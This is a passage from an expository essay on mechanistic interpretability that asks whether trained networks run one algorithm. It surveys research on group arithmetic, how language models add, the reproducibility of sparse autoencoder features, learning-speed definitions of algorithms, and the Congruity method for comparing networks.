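Wu and colleagues tested each account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. Proofs based on the coset account never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. Proofs based on the merged account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but nothing for about half of them. Checking these proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. In many of the failures, the researchers found that the vector a varied between units or that some pairs of vectors were missing. They also repeated Stander and colleagues'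 interventions on a network that could not fit the coset account. The results pointed the same way as before, so the interventions were weak evidence for that account. A failed proof is also weak evidence against an account, because the proof may have made overly pessimistic assumptions.

All 100 networks had the same architecture and solved the task, but 45 of them departed from the merged account in at least one of the two ways. The networks in which *a* varied had higher loss and larger weights, so Wu and colleagues suggest that training left them with a worse solution. That solution could be called a poor version of the same algorithm or a different algorithm, and the proofs don't establish which description is correct.

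### What the mergers show

The merger of the matrix and coset accounts of group arithmetic is the best support for the view that the networks ran one algorithm all along. Wu and colleagues merged the accounts by adding detail. A unit's input weights fit their description if and only if they have both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern, so each earlier team had correctly described part of the structure of the same weights. The merged account explained something that the matrix account couldn't and gave guarantees that neither earlier account could, at least for about half the networks.

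McCracken and colleagues merged the clock and the pizza mostly by leaving out detail. Leaving out enough detail would merge any networks that compute the same function. They stop well short of that, and breadth-first search shows that a coarser description can be useful, but that doesn't make the finer differences illusory. They also conjecture that networks trained on any group use approximate cosets, and they treat the work of Stander and colleagues as refuting the matrix account. The results for five objects suggest otherwise, because the networks had both patterns and the coset account alone guaranteed nothing.

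These disputes are mostly about whether different networks share an algorithm, not whether each network runs just one. In these disputes, researchers have not clearly produced two complete and incompatible accounts that fit the same network at the same level of detail. When accounts conflicted, closer study either favoured one or showed that both were incomplete. However, the researchers had already chosen to describe the networks in terms of waves, matrices and weighted sums, and different terms might have allowed other accounts.

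A swap test could help decide whether the clock and the pizza are the same procedure. On the 12-number clock, 1 + 2 and 10 + 5 have the same sum. In a network with several circles, a researcher could swap the hidden layer's information about just one circle between these two pairs. In a clock, no score should change, because both pairs give the point (0, 1). In a pizza, replacing the values for 1 + 2 with those for 10 + 5 should cut that circle's contribution to the right answer from 0.97 to 0.26. The other circles might keep the answer correct, so the researcher would have to measure the scores as well as the IIA.

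If networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention both showed the drop, they would be running the same procedure at this level, and the original division into clocks and pizzas would have been a mistake. If only the constant-attention networks showed it, there would be two procedures at this level and one at the level of the template, so the number of algorithms would depend on the level of description. Each network could still be running one algorithm at each level. To disprove that, someone would have to find a single circle in a single network that passed the tests for both procedures.

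## What has been found inside language models

Language models also learn to add, but only as a by-product of learning to predict text. Three research groups have looked inside such models to see how they add. One found a large collection of narrow rules, another found numbers arranged on circles, and the third found separate calculations of the answer's rough size and its last digit. If a model runs only one algorithm, these accounts can all be complete only if they describe the same thing in different terms.

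### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. These models read and write a number such as 226 as a single token, or unit of text, so they must produce the whole answer at once. The researchers covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using only problems that the models got right.

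The researchers identified the components that mattered by replacing each one's activation with its activation on an unrelated problem and measuring how the probabilities of the two problems' answers changed. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the final position in the text, where blocks of hidden units in the second half of the model then produce the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer.

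About 200 hidden units per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for the later part of the circuit. Many of them respond to a recognisable pattern. One is most active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of 158, but also those of 157 and 159. Other units respond when the first number is even. No single unit picks out the answer, but the small increases add up, and the right answer usually ends with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call each unit's rule a heuristic, and conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

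An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one heuristic. The standard was fairly loose, since the problems that activated a unit only had to overlap by 60% with those the heuristic covers. The better evidence is that disabling all the units for one heuristic cut accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and did less damage on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 units per layer, chosen to suit each problem, brought accuracy close to zero.

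The account explains the models' mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected the smaller Llama model to fail where too few rules applied, but the problems it got wrong had more matching units on average than those it got right. On the problems it got wrong, the units' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. The researchers also point out that they defined the types of heuristic themselves, so the model may divide up the work differently.

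### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. In all three, the activations for a number roughly fit a generalised helix, which combines a position along a straight line with positions on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the clock procedure, which amounts to adding the two numbers' angles on each circle.

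| Circle repeats every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, 195, … |

On the largest circle, 94 and 96 are only 3.6° away from 95, so the smaller circles help rule them out. But 95 and 195 have the same position on every circle, so the model must use the straight line, or something else, to distinguish them.

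To test the helix, the researchers ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the helix values for the right one. At the best layer for each method, this raised the right answer's score in GPT-J 86% as much as inserting the real activations did. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

They then traced the procedure through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the final position. Hidden blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. Eleven of the 28 hidden blocks produced 95% of the effect of all 28. Within the blocks, 1% of the units were enough to complete 80% of the problems. Replacing the inputs to those units with formulas made of straight lines and waves preserved about 75% of the performance achieved with the real inputs.

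The formulas show which quantities the units respond to but not how the model combines them, so the 75% does not measure how much of the addition the clock procedure explains. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities behind the clock, but acknowledge that the clock could be "one method of an ensemble". The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

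### Rough size and last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They trained a substitute made of 30 million "features" for the model's hidden blocks. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. The researchers traced which features influenced which others on a single prompt, grouped similar ones by hand, and tested the resulting diagram by changing the activity of those groups in the original model.

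"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two paths that a model uses to add 36 and 59. One combines "about 36" and "about 60" into a sum of about 92. The other works like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal, which meant adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18 in the table. This is good evidence that the model uses the table, because changing an intermediate step had the expected effect even in a task that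 doesn't look like arithmetic.

Lindsey and colleagues don't report what share of Haiku's additions the two paths explain. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to one part of the text rather than another. How the model recognises that a citation calls for addition is still an open question.

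The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. Its reply described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. When they traced the answer 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before. The reply was partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9, but the tracing showed that it estimates the total instead of carrying the 1. Their explanation is that a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic separately.

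Their method could have missed a carry, but the model's reply is not evidence that there was one. The reply is mistaken if it names a step that the model doesn't take, whether or not the model runs exactly one algorithm.

### Whether the accounts conflict

Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't explain why one found heuristics and the other found a clock. They agree that attention heads bring the numbers to the final position and that hidden blocks do most of the remaining computation. Some of their disagreement comes from describing the same units in different terms. Suppose a unit receives a wave that repeats every ten numbers, with a peak of 1 at sums ending in 5. The wave is 0.81 at sums ending in 4 or 6 and lower elsewhere, so if the unit becomes active only above 0.9, it responds only to sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a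 heuristic about the last digit, Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that the unit reads one circle of the helix, and both descriptions would be correct.

Heuristics might also be parts of a more orderly procedure. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits in Llama 3 8B for the ones, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. In a small exploratory check, individual units tended to have heuristics that suited their circuit. For example, a unit that responds to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit, and one that responds to even results was in the ones circuit. Each heuristic could be one unit's rough version of a step in a digit-by-digit method. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that classifying units one at a time can make an organised procedure look like an unordered collection of heuristics.

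The conflict is over the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. A trigonometric identity would treat every pair of digits alike, whereas a table like Haiku's needs separate entries for different pairs. A complete table would give the same last digit as the identity for every sum, but disabling components might show which one a model uses. If GPT-J uses a table, disabling the entry for 6 and 9 should spoil 36 + 59 but not 37 + 58, which has the same answer. If it multiplies sines and cosines, disabling one of the products should affect many sums. Until someone finds the components that carry out this step, the evidence supports a helix before and after the addition but doesn't show that GPT-J uses a clock to get from one to the other.

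Later work has found more circles but hasn't settled the question. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. In *a geometric calculator*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, a model that has to work out a month adds 6 and 8 on separate circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The resulting positions together represent 14. A circle of 12 would seem more natural for months, so the model appears to be reusing a general method for addition. Goodfire tested this idea by moving the model's activations along all the circles at once. But it enlarged the circles to many times their natural size, and such unusual activations might affect the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

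Models that write one digit per token start with the leftmost digit, so they must work out the carry before writing the digits to its right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B does this on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous "carry potential" and rounds it down to get the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the first digit of the answer is 6.

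If the estimate is slightly noisy, mistakes should usually be off by one and should cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues found both patterns. In the schoolbook method, carry potentials of 0.5 and 0.98 both mean carrying nothing, but this model is more likely to go wrong at 0.98. One could describe the model as running the schoolbook method with noise, or as running a different algorithm in which carrying is a matter of degree. The evidence comes mainly from the last layer, where the activations already cluster by the digit the model is about to write, so it doesn't show how the model calculates the estimate.

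The work on Qwen doesn't contradict the account of Haiku, or the finding that an apparent carry variable in Llama3.1-8B was a false positive. Haiku and Llama were tested on shorter sums, and Llama writes each answer as one token. Nikankin and colleagues had warned that conclusions might differ for models that read digits separately. Different language models may add in different ways, even if each model uses only one.

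### Where one algorithm ends and another begins

A mixture of heuristics makes it hard to say what *the* algorithm would include. In the smaller Llama model, about 45% of the important units for each operation are important only for that operation, and the rest are shared with at least one other. One could say that the model runs four overlapping algorithms or a single algorithm for arithmetic. The length of the list of rules also depends on how many units the researchers chose to count as important and how closely they required a unit to fit a heuristic.

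A model can use different parts of the mixture for different inputs. The problem 226 − 68 meets two conditions, an even first number and a result between 150 and 180, while 331 − 20 meets neither, so the two answers depend partly on different units. If each combination of parts counted as an algorithm, a model would have a very large number of algorithms.

One reply is that a program with many "if" statements is still one program. The algorithm would be to apply every rule whose condition holds, add up the support for each answer, and choose the answer with the most. On this view the network does run one algorithm, but most of the algorithm's content is in the list of rules and their strengths, which involves thousands of units for each operation. The algorithm is still much simpler than the whole network, though not nearly as simple as the four steps of the clock. It also has no clear boundary,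 because removing one unit hardly changes the procedure, even though removing all of them destroys it. Blass's example is similar, since gradual changes in the size of the stacks of exam papers turned mergesort into insertion sort.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make an exception for models with faulty heuristics. Llama3.1-8B may use heuristics for two-digit sums, but it gets 98% of them right, so it isn't obvious whether the exception applies to it.

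Mixtures also occur outside arithmetic. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports them for comparisons of quantities. Lindsey and colleagues describe a clearer case in Haiku, which correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One path goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento, so the middle step matters. Another path goes directly from Dallas to Austin. The researchers found several paths to the answer on almost every prompt, some working together and others competing.

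The model could have learned both a direct association and the two-step method for a familiar city such as Dallas, but it might have only the two-step method for an obscure town. A researcher can treat the two paths as a single algorithm in which their relative strength varies with the input. Treating them as separate algorithms is more useful for predicting the model's mistakes, because the direct association can fail on unfamiliar cities while the two-step method still works. The tracing results are consistent with either way of counting.

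### Lists of parts that depend on the tool

The three accounts of addition divide the models into different parts. Nikankin and colleagues used individual units, Kantamneni and Tegmark used waves, and Lindsey and colleagues used the features of a trained substitute. If the parts depend on the tool, the steps of the algorithm may depend on it too. The best evidence about this comes from sparse autoencoders, which are widely used to find features.

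A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy the activations of a larger one. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Its second half, the decoder, assigns a direction to each number and adds up the directions of the active ones to rebuild the original activations. Researchers call the entries in the list features and work out what each one means from the texts that activate it. They hope that each feature, unlike many single units, responds to only one thing.

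An autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. If features are real parts of a model, autoencoders with different seeds should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with different seeds on one layer of a small Pythia model, using the same data in the same order. They paired each of the roughly 32,000 features in one with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same pair, and the paired directions were within about 45 degrees.

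The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When nine autoencoders were trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a list of features usefully divides up a model's activations but is not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

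Not every study has found so much variation. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust to a change of seed, though it compared only two seeds. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds for smaller autoencoders, for longer training, and for an older type of autoencoder that penalises activity instead of fixing how many features can be active. The share of features that survive a change of seed therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's design and training. As with circuit searches, different results don't prove that there is no correct list of features.

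In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of a correct list more directly. A canonical list would be unique and complete, and its features would not break down into smaller ones. Using a test they call stitching, they showed that autoencoders' lists are incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, and found that features from a large autoencoder often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. They suggest looking for canonical units with other methods, or choosing the size of the autoencoder to suit the task. If the size is chosen that way, the number of parts an autoencoder finds in a model would depend on the researcher's purpose.

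*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimated how likely each autoencoder feature was to reappear with a new seed, across many models, layers and types of autoencoder. The stable features contributed most to rebuilding the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. But they reflected small groups of dimensions that did reappear, so they weren't just noise.

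The helix suggests how this could happen. A number's position on one of the circles is a point in a plane, and an autoencoder has to describe that plane with separate directions. Many sets of directions would work, so autoencoders trained from different seeds may learn different directions for the same plane. A defender of the one-algorithm view could treat the plane as the real part of the model and the directions as an arbitrary choice, like the order of a network's units. This defence doesn't cover features that break down into smaller ones, because there the disagreement is about how finely to divide the model. Good performance can't show that a list of features is the right one either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

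The substitute that Lindsey and colleagues trained for Haiku also describes activations with features that are rarely active, so another training run might divide the addition paths differently, for example by splitting the feature for 6 and 9 or merging it with others. The change from 1995 to 1998 would still need an explanation, because it happened in Haiku itself. That experiment supports the claim that Haiku combines the last digits of the two numbers, but it doesn't show how many steps the addition has.

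## Evidence from learning speed and from comparing networks

When researchers look for an algorithm's steps inside a network, the result depends on which parts they count as steps. They can also watch how a system changes as it learns something new or loses something it had learned. Philosophers of language developed this idea in the 1980s, in a dispute about the rules that speakers follow.

### Two theories of one language

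W. V. Quine asked what could make it true that a speaker follows one set of grammatical rules rather than another when both allow exactly the same sentences. The speaker's behaviour fits both sets, and few people can state the rules they follow. Gareth Evans's *Reply: Semantic theory and tacit knowledge* (1981) took up a similar question about meaning, using an invented language of 100 sentences, each joining one of ten names to one of ten predicates.

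Wright (1986) explains in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* that a theory of this language could list what each sentence means, which takes 100 axioms. Another theory needs only 21. Ten specify what the names refer to, ten specify what the predicates are true of, and one specifies that a sentence is true if its predicate is true of the thing named. For each sentence, the two theories give the same meaning, just as 2x+2 and 2(x+1) give the same output for each number x.

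Evans thought the choice between them could still be a matter of fact. On his account, a speaker who tacitly knows the shorter theory has 20 internal states, one for each word, and each state helps explain how the speaker understands the ten sentences containing that word. A speaker who knows the list has 100 separate states. Evans did not regard these states as beliefs. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous can use that belief to avoid it, protect a relative or harm an enemy, but the state behind a word only helps the speaker understand sentences.

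Learning and forgetting provide evidence about the states. Suppose a learner has met the sentences for "John is bald", "John is happy" and "Harry is bald", and now understands the sentence for "Harry is happy" without having met it. That favours the shorter theory over a list, in which each sentence could be learned or lost separately. An illness that destroys the understanding of all ten sentences about John at once also favours the shorter theory.

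Wright accepts that such evidence would be important, but doubts that it favours axioms about the meanings of words. One could keep the list of 100 sentences and add that a single brain state underlies all the sentences about John. Someone who thinks that networks have no algorithms could similarly accept every fact about a network's function and causal structure, but deny that an algorithm adds anything. One could reply that all anyone means by an algorithm is a description of the causal structure that also yields the function. According to the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), Miller defends theories of meaning in a similar way.

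Wright also noticed that Evans gave the 21 axioms only 20 states. Each word's state covers how the word combines with others, so no separate state corresponds to the axiom about combination. Martin Davies considered a theory with 20 axioms, in which each predicate's axiom includes the rule for combining it with names. Losing a word would have the same effect under either theory, so Davies proposed looking at how speakers revise what they know. A speaker with a single rule for combining words could change all 100 sentences by revising that rule, while a speaker without one would have to revise the axioms for all ten predicates.

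Davies had a further reason for adding revision. He imagined a speaker who uses the list and stores the 100 meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which two kinds of nutrient keep alive. If the nutrients flow along the rows and columns, a blockage destroys the stored meaning of every sentence containing a certain name or predicate. The speaker then loses language in the pattern that Evans took as evidence for the shorter theory, but only because of how the nutrients reach the cells. Davies concluded that the causal structure must be sensitive to the information it carries, and he thought revision tests this. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* objects that revision is just another causal pattern, so someone could presumably construct a similar counterexample for it.

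### Learning speed as a definition

Davies treated revision as evidence about a speaker's internal structure. Morrison goes further and proposes defining the algorithm a network implements by how quickly the network learns other functions. He calls this the "learning aptitude definition". He measures speed in training steps and predicts that a network will need fewer of them when the new function requires fewer changes to its algorithm.

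| New function | Changes to 2x+2 | Changes to 2(x+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4x+2 | One: 2 becomes 4 | Two: 4(x+½) |
| 4x+4 | Two: both 2s become 4 | One: 4(x+1) |

A network that implements 2x+2 should therefore learn 4x+2 faster than 4x+4, and a network that implements 2(x+1) should learn 4x+4 faster. A network that had memorised four outputs would have to change all four in either case, so it should learn both at the same speed. Morrison compares the numbers in an algorithm to knobs that training has to turn. The knobs are hard to find in the network because they emerge from the whole process that adjusts its weights, but he thinks they are real.

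Morrison trained two networks on 2x+2. They had the same architecture, with hidden layers of eight, four and eight units, but started from different random weights. He then retrained them on three pairs of functions: 4x+2 and 4x+4, 8x+2 and 8x+8, and 12x+2 and 12x+12. One network learned the second function in each pair faster, so by his definition it does not implement 2x+2 but might implement 2(x+1). The other network learned the first function in each pair faster.

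Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, repeated the experiment with 100 networks and six pairs of functions, each pairing kx+2 with kx+k for some larger slope k. They counted a network as faster on one function of a pair if its loss on that function was lower in more than 60% of the training batches they compared. They attributed an algorithm to a network if at least five of the six pairs favoured it. By this test, 13 networks ran 2x+2, 54 ran 2(x+1), and 33 could not be assigned to either. When they added two more pairs and tried every set of six from the eight, the results agreed about 85% of the time.

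Other methods did not reveal the same division. Both 2x and x+1 could be read perfectly from every hidden layer of every network, as expected, since each is a simple conversion of the input. Networks in the same group had activations no more similar than networks in different groups, and their weights were only slightly more similar. A small model trained to predict a network's group from its 101 weights and biases was right at best 65% of the time. That failure is weak evidence, because the model had only 80 networks to learn from.

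They also tested image classifiers. In one task, the label depended on which of two groups a shape belonged to, as well as on its colour, background and size. A network might detect a whole group, such as squares and circles, with a joint detector, or it might detect each shape separately. A network with joint detectors should be slow to learn new labels that split a group. By this measure, 29 of 60 networks had joint detectors and 24 had separate ones. With three-dimensional shapes, 20 had joint detectors and 36 had separate ones. Individual shapes were about equally easy to read from the activations of both kinds of network, although one might expect squares and circles to be harder to distinguish if a joint detector had merged them. A related poster, *Using transfer learning to identify a neural network's algorithm* (2025), describes a similar division among networks that classify ellipses,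 which the standard analyses again did not reveal.

### What the speeds reflect

Chance does not explain the results for the 100 networks. If each of the six comparisons were a coin toss, about 22 networks would be assigned an algorithm, and Morrison and colleagues put the probability of reaching 67 at less than one in ten trillion. Neither kind of function starts with much of an advantage, since the initial squared errors for kx+2 and kx+k differ by only about 0.1% over the inputs they used, from −50 to 50. But the six comparisons are nearly the same test with different slopes. A network that tends to raise its constant along with its slope will learn kx+k faster every time, so the agreement shows that networks have stable learning tendencies, but not that these tendencies come from algorithms.

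The scale of the weights can produce such a tendency. For example, a network with one hidden unit and no ReLU could compute x+1 in the hidden unit and double it in the output unit. A definition of "same algorithm" should ignore rescalings such as multiplying the hidden unit's weight and bias by four and dividing the output weight by four.

We now retrain both versions on inputs from −50 to 50 with gradient descent, the standard method of reducing the error in small steps. Over that range, errors in the slope matter far more than errors in the constant, so training corrects the slope before the hidden bias has changed much. The slope is the product of the hidden weight and the output weight. Each weight changes in proportion to the other, so the smaller one grows more. The output weight also multiplies the hidden bias, so the constant rises as the output weight grows.

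| Version | Hidden unit | Output weight before | Output weight when the slope reaches 4 | Function at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | x + 1 | 2 | 2.40 | about 4x + 2.4 |
| Rescaled | 4x + 4 | 0.5 | 0.98 | about 4x + 3.9 |

The original is now close to 4x+2, and the rescaled version is close to 4x+4. The same contrast appears for the other five slopes. Someone applying the learning test would therefore conclude that the original uses 2x+2, although its hidden unit holds x+1, and that the rescaled version uses 2(x+1). The calculation doesn't show that scale explains the results for the larger networks, which have ReLU units and several layers. Researchers could check whether it does by rescaling the units of those networks and repeating the test.

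Morrison and colleagues describe a difficult case for the learning aptitude definition. They built a network by hand that multiplies its input by a weight of 2 and adds a second weight, also 2. When retrained with ordinary gradient descent, it learned 4x+2 faster than 4x+4. With a learning rule that also penalised differences between the two weights, it learned 4x+4 faster. The likely reason is that the weights can stay equal as both rise to 4 for 4x+4, but must differ for 4x+2. Before retraining, the network has the same weights and activations under both rules, yet the definition gives it a different algorithm for each.

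Morrison accepts that a network's algorithm depends on its learning rule and training data. He says this is less objectionable than it first seems, but his full argument was still in an unpublished manuscript in 2025. The dependence seems easier to accept for brains, whose ways of learning are part of how they work, than for language models. A company can train a language model with one rule, fix its weights, and later retrain a copy with another rule. One could say that only the original rule counts, but then the algorithm would depend on the network's history as well as on what it does now. Morrison and colleagues note that their method can't attribute an algorithm to a network that can't learn.

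Neural networks may even have an equivalent of Davies's nutrients. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows how to design a network so that training it by gradient descent carries out any chosen efficient learning algorithm. A designer could presumably use a similar method to make a network learn 4x+4 quickly, whatever steps it currently takes to compute 2x+2. Ordinary networks aren't designed this way, so learning speed could still be useful evidence about them. But the construction counts against using learning speed to define which algorithm a network runs.

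Morrison and colleagues leave open whether matching parts or learning speed should determine which algorithm a network implements. If matching parts are the best guide, there is currently no reason to trust the attributions based on learning speed, though better analyses might one day find parts that match them. If learning speed settles the matter, a network can implement an algorithm without having parts that correspond to its steps. Such an algorithm would help to predict how a network responds to retraining, but it would be a poor guide to editing because it doesn't predict what happens when someone changes an internal value. In a talk with the same title, Morrison (2025) describes the target more narrowly, as a system's "cognitive psychology algorithm". The network could still have a different algorithm in the sense that interpretability researchers use.

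### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks share an interpretation, their term for an algorithm at a chosen level of detail, without trying to identify that interpretation. They allow for approximate matches by measuring the distance between the sets of networks that implement each interpretation. This distance is the furthest that any network in either set lies from the nearest network in the other set.

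Nobody can list every implementation, so they estimate equivalence with a procedure they call Congruity:

1. Make a variant of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. The variant should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Measure how accurately linear maps can convert the activations of one network into those of another, in both directions.
3. For each of the two networks, check whether it is closer to its own variant than to the other network.
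4. Repeat with new variants. If p and q are the shares of trials in which the two networks are closer to their own variants, the score is 1 − abs(p + q − 1).

If each network is always closer to its own variants, p and q are both 1 and the score is 0. If the variants are no closer than the other network, p and q are about ½ and the score is about 1. The formula has a weakness, because p = 1 and q = 0 also give a score of 1. This could happen even when the two networks are easy to tell apart, if one network's variants are nearly identical to it and the other's vary widely.

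Sun and Toneva prove two bounds that relate activations to interpretations. Let D be the distance between the sets of implementations, and d the difference between the networks' activations that remains after the best linear maps. In simplified form, the bounds are

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + s + 2ω

D ≥ (d − s) / (L + 1)

Here κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation vary. s covers both how much the networks' outputs differ and how far their activations are from being linearly related to those outputs. ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of the circuit from the activations, and L limits how sharply the activations can change when the circuit changes.

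The lower bound means that very different activations imply different interpretations, provided s and L are small. The upper bound is less useful because similar activations guarantee similar interpretations only when κ₁ and κ₂ are small, that is, when each interpretation leaves little freedom in how a network carries it out. Interpretability researchers usually hope to find algorithms that leave out most of a network's details, and these tend to have large κ.

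Comparing activations with a linear map that can add a constant can't separate networks that run the standard pair of algorithms, 2x+2 and 2(x+1). If one network's hidden unit holds 2x and the other's holds x+1, such a map converts either activation into the other exactly. This is a fault only if the two algorithms really are different.

Sun and Toneva tried Congruity on GPT-2 and Pythia models doing the name task, using ten variants of each model and 200 sentences. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 Small and Medium share a circuit and that Pythia models of different sizes share another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that one could study the much smaller Pythia-160M to understand how Pythia-2.8b does the task. The result is promising, but models in a family also share training text and many design choices, which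 could make their activations alike for reasons unrelated to the name task. A better test would compare models from one family that solve a task differently.

They also compared two tasks within GPT-2, naming a word's part of speech (as in "tree: noun") and predicting the next token in ordinary text. The score was 0.48 for all tokens, and about the same for articles and prepositions. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which supports their expectation that these predictions depend mainly on grammar. The score for all tokens is hard to interpret, however, because both tasks use the same model and could share activations for many reasons.

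The researcher still chooses the level of interpretation. Sun and Toneva say that it depends wholly on the changes used to make the variants. If a researcher allows only tiny changes, networks with small differences will count as having different interpretations. More networks will count as sharing an interpretation when the changes are more drastic. Two networks can therefore share an interpretation at one level and not at another, and the test can give a result at each level without implying that either network runs a single algorithm.

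### Networks built from known programs

To check whether Congruity works, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose programs they already knew. Researchers can make such networks by writing a program in RASP, a small language whose operations match those of a transformer, and compiling it into weights with a tool called Tracr. These weights look unlike those of trained networks, so another project, InterpBench, trains networks to carry out known programs with more natural weights.

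Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence. The other two rely on counting, since ten numbers drawn from 1 to 10 must include each one if none repeats. The researchers hard-coded a transformer for each program, then used InterpBench's technique to make 100 variants of each with different weights and architectures. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

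Congruity was high between networks built from the same program and lower between those built from different ones. Scores within the sorting group averaged 0.43, while those between sorting and counting programs averaged 0.01. A method that wasn't given the programs could therefore detect their effects on the activations, and the scores reflected broad similarity between programs as well as exact matches. However, all the variants for a program came from a single hard-coded transformer, so they could share incidental features of that transformer. Comparing two transformers written by different people for the same program would show how much those features affect the scores.

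Two programs can produce the same weights, so knowing which program someone compiled into these networks doesn't show that they run only that algorithm. Suppose one programmer writes "double the input, then add 2", and the compiler stores each value unchanged. The hidden unit holds 2x and the output unit adds 2. Another programmer writes "add 1, then double", and uses a compiler that stores the intermediate value v as 2v − 2. Since v is x + 1, the hidden unit again holds 2x. The output unit adds 2 to get 2v, so the two networks are identical.

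If the designer's program determined which algorithm a network runs, these identical networks would run different algorithms. Someone could accept that, since the purpose of a tool often depends on who made it and why. But then the algorithm is a fact about the network's origin, and examining the network could never reveal it. One could also say that the two programs implement the same algorithm but store a value differently. The algorithm can then still be in the network, but the designer's program no longer determines what counts as the same algorithm.

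Even when researchers have deliberately built a program into a network, a different program can also fit that network. Sutter and colleagues found that non-linear maps could fit a second logical formula to networks trained to use an equivalent one.

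## Choosing between algorithms by simplicity, proof and use

The second formula that Sutter and colleagues fitted to their networks needed an elaborate map, and the squaring algorithm for 2x+2 includes two steps that cancel out. Both seem needlessly complicated, which is a reason to reject them. If simplicity always favoured one algorithm, no matter who measured it, we could use it to single out an algorithm, which swap tests can't do.

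### Real patterns

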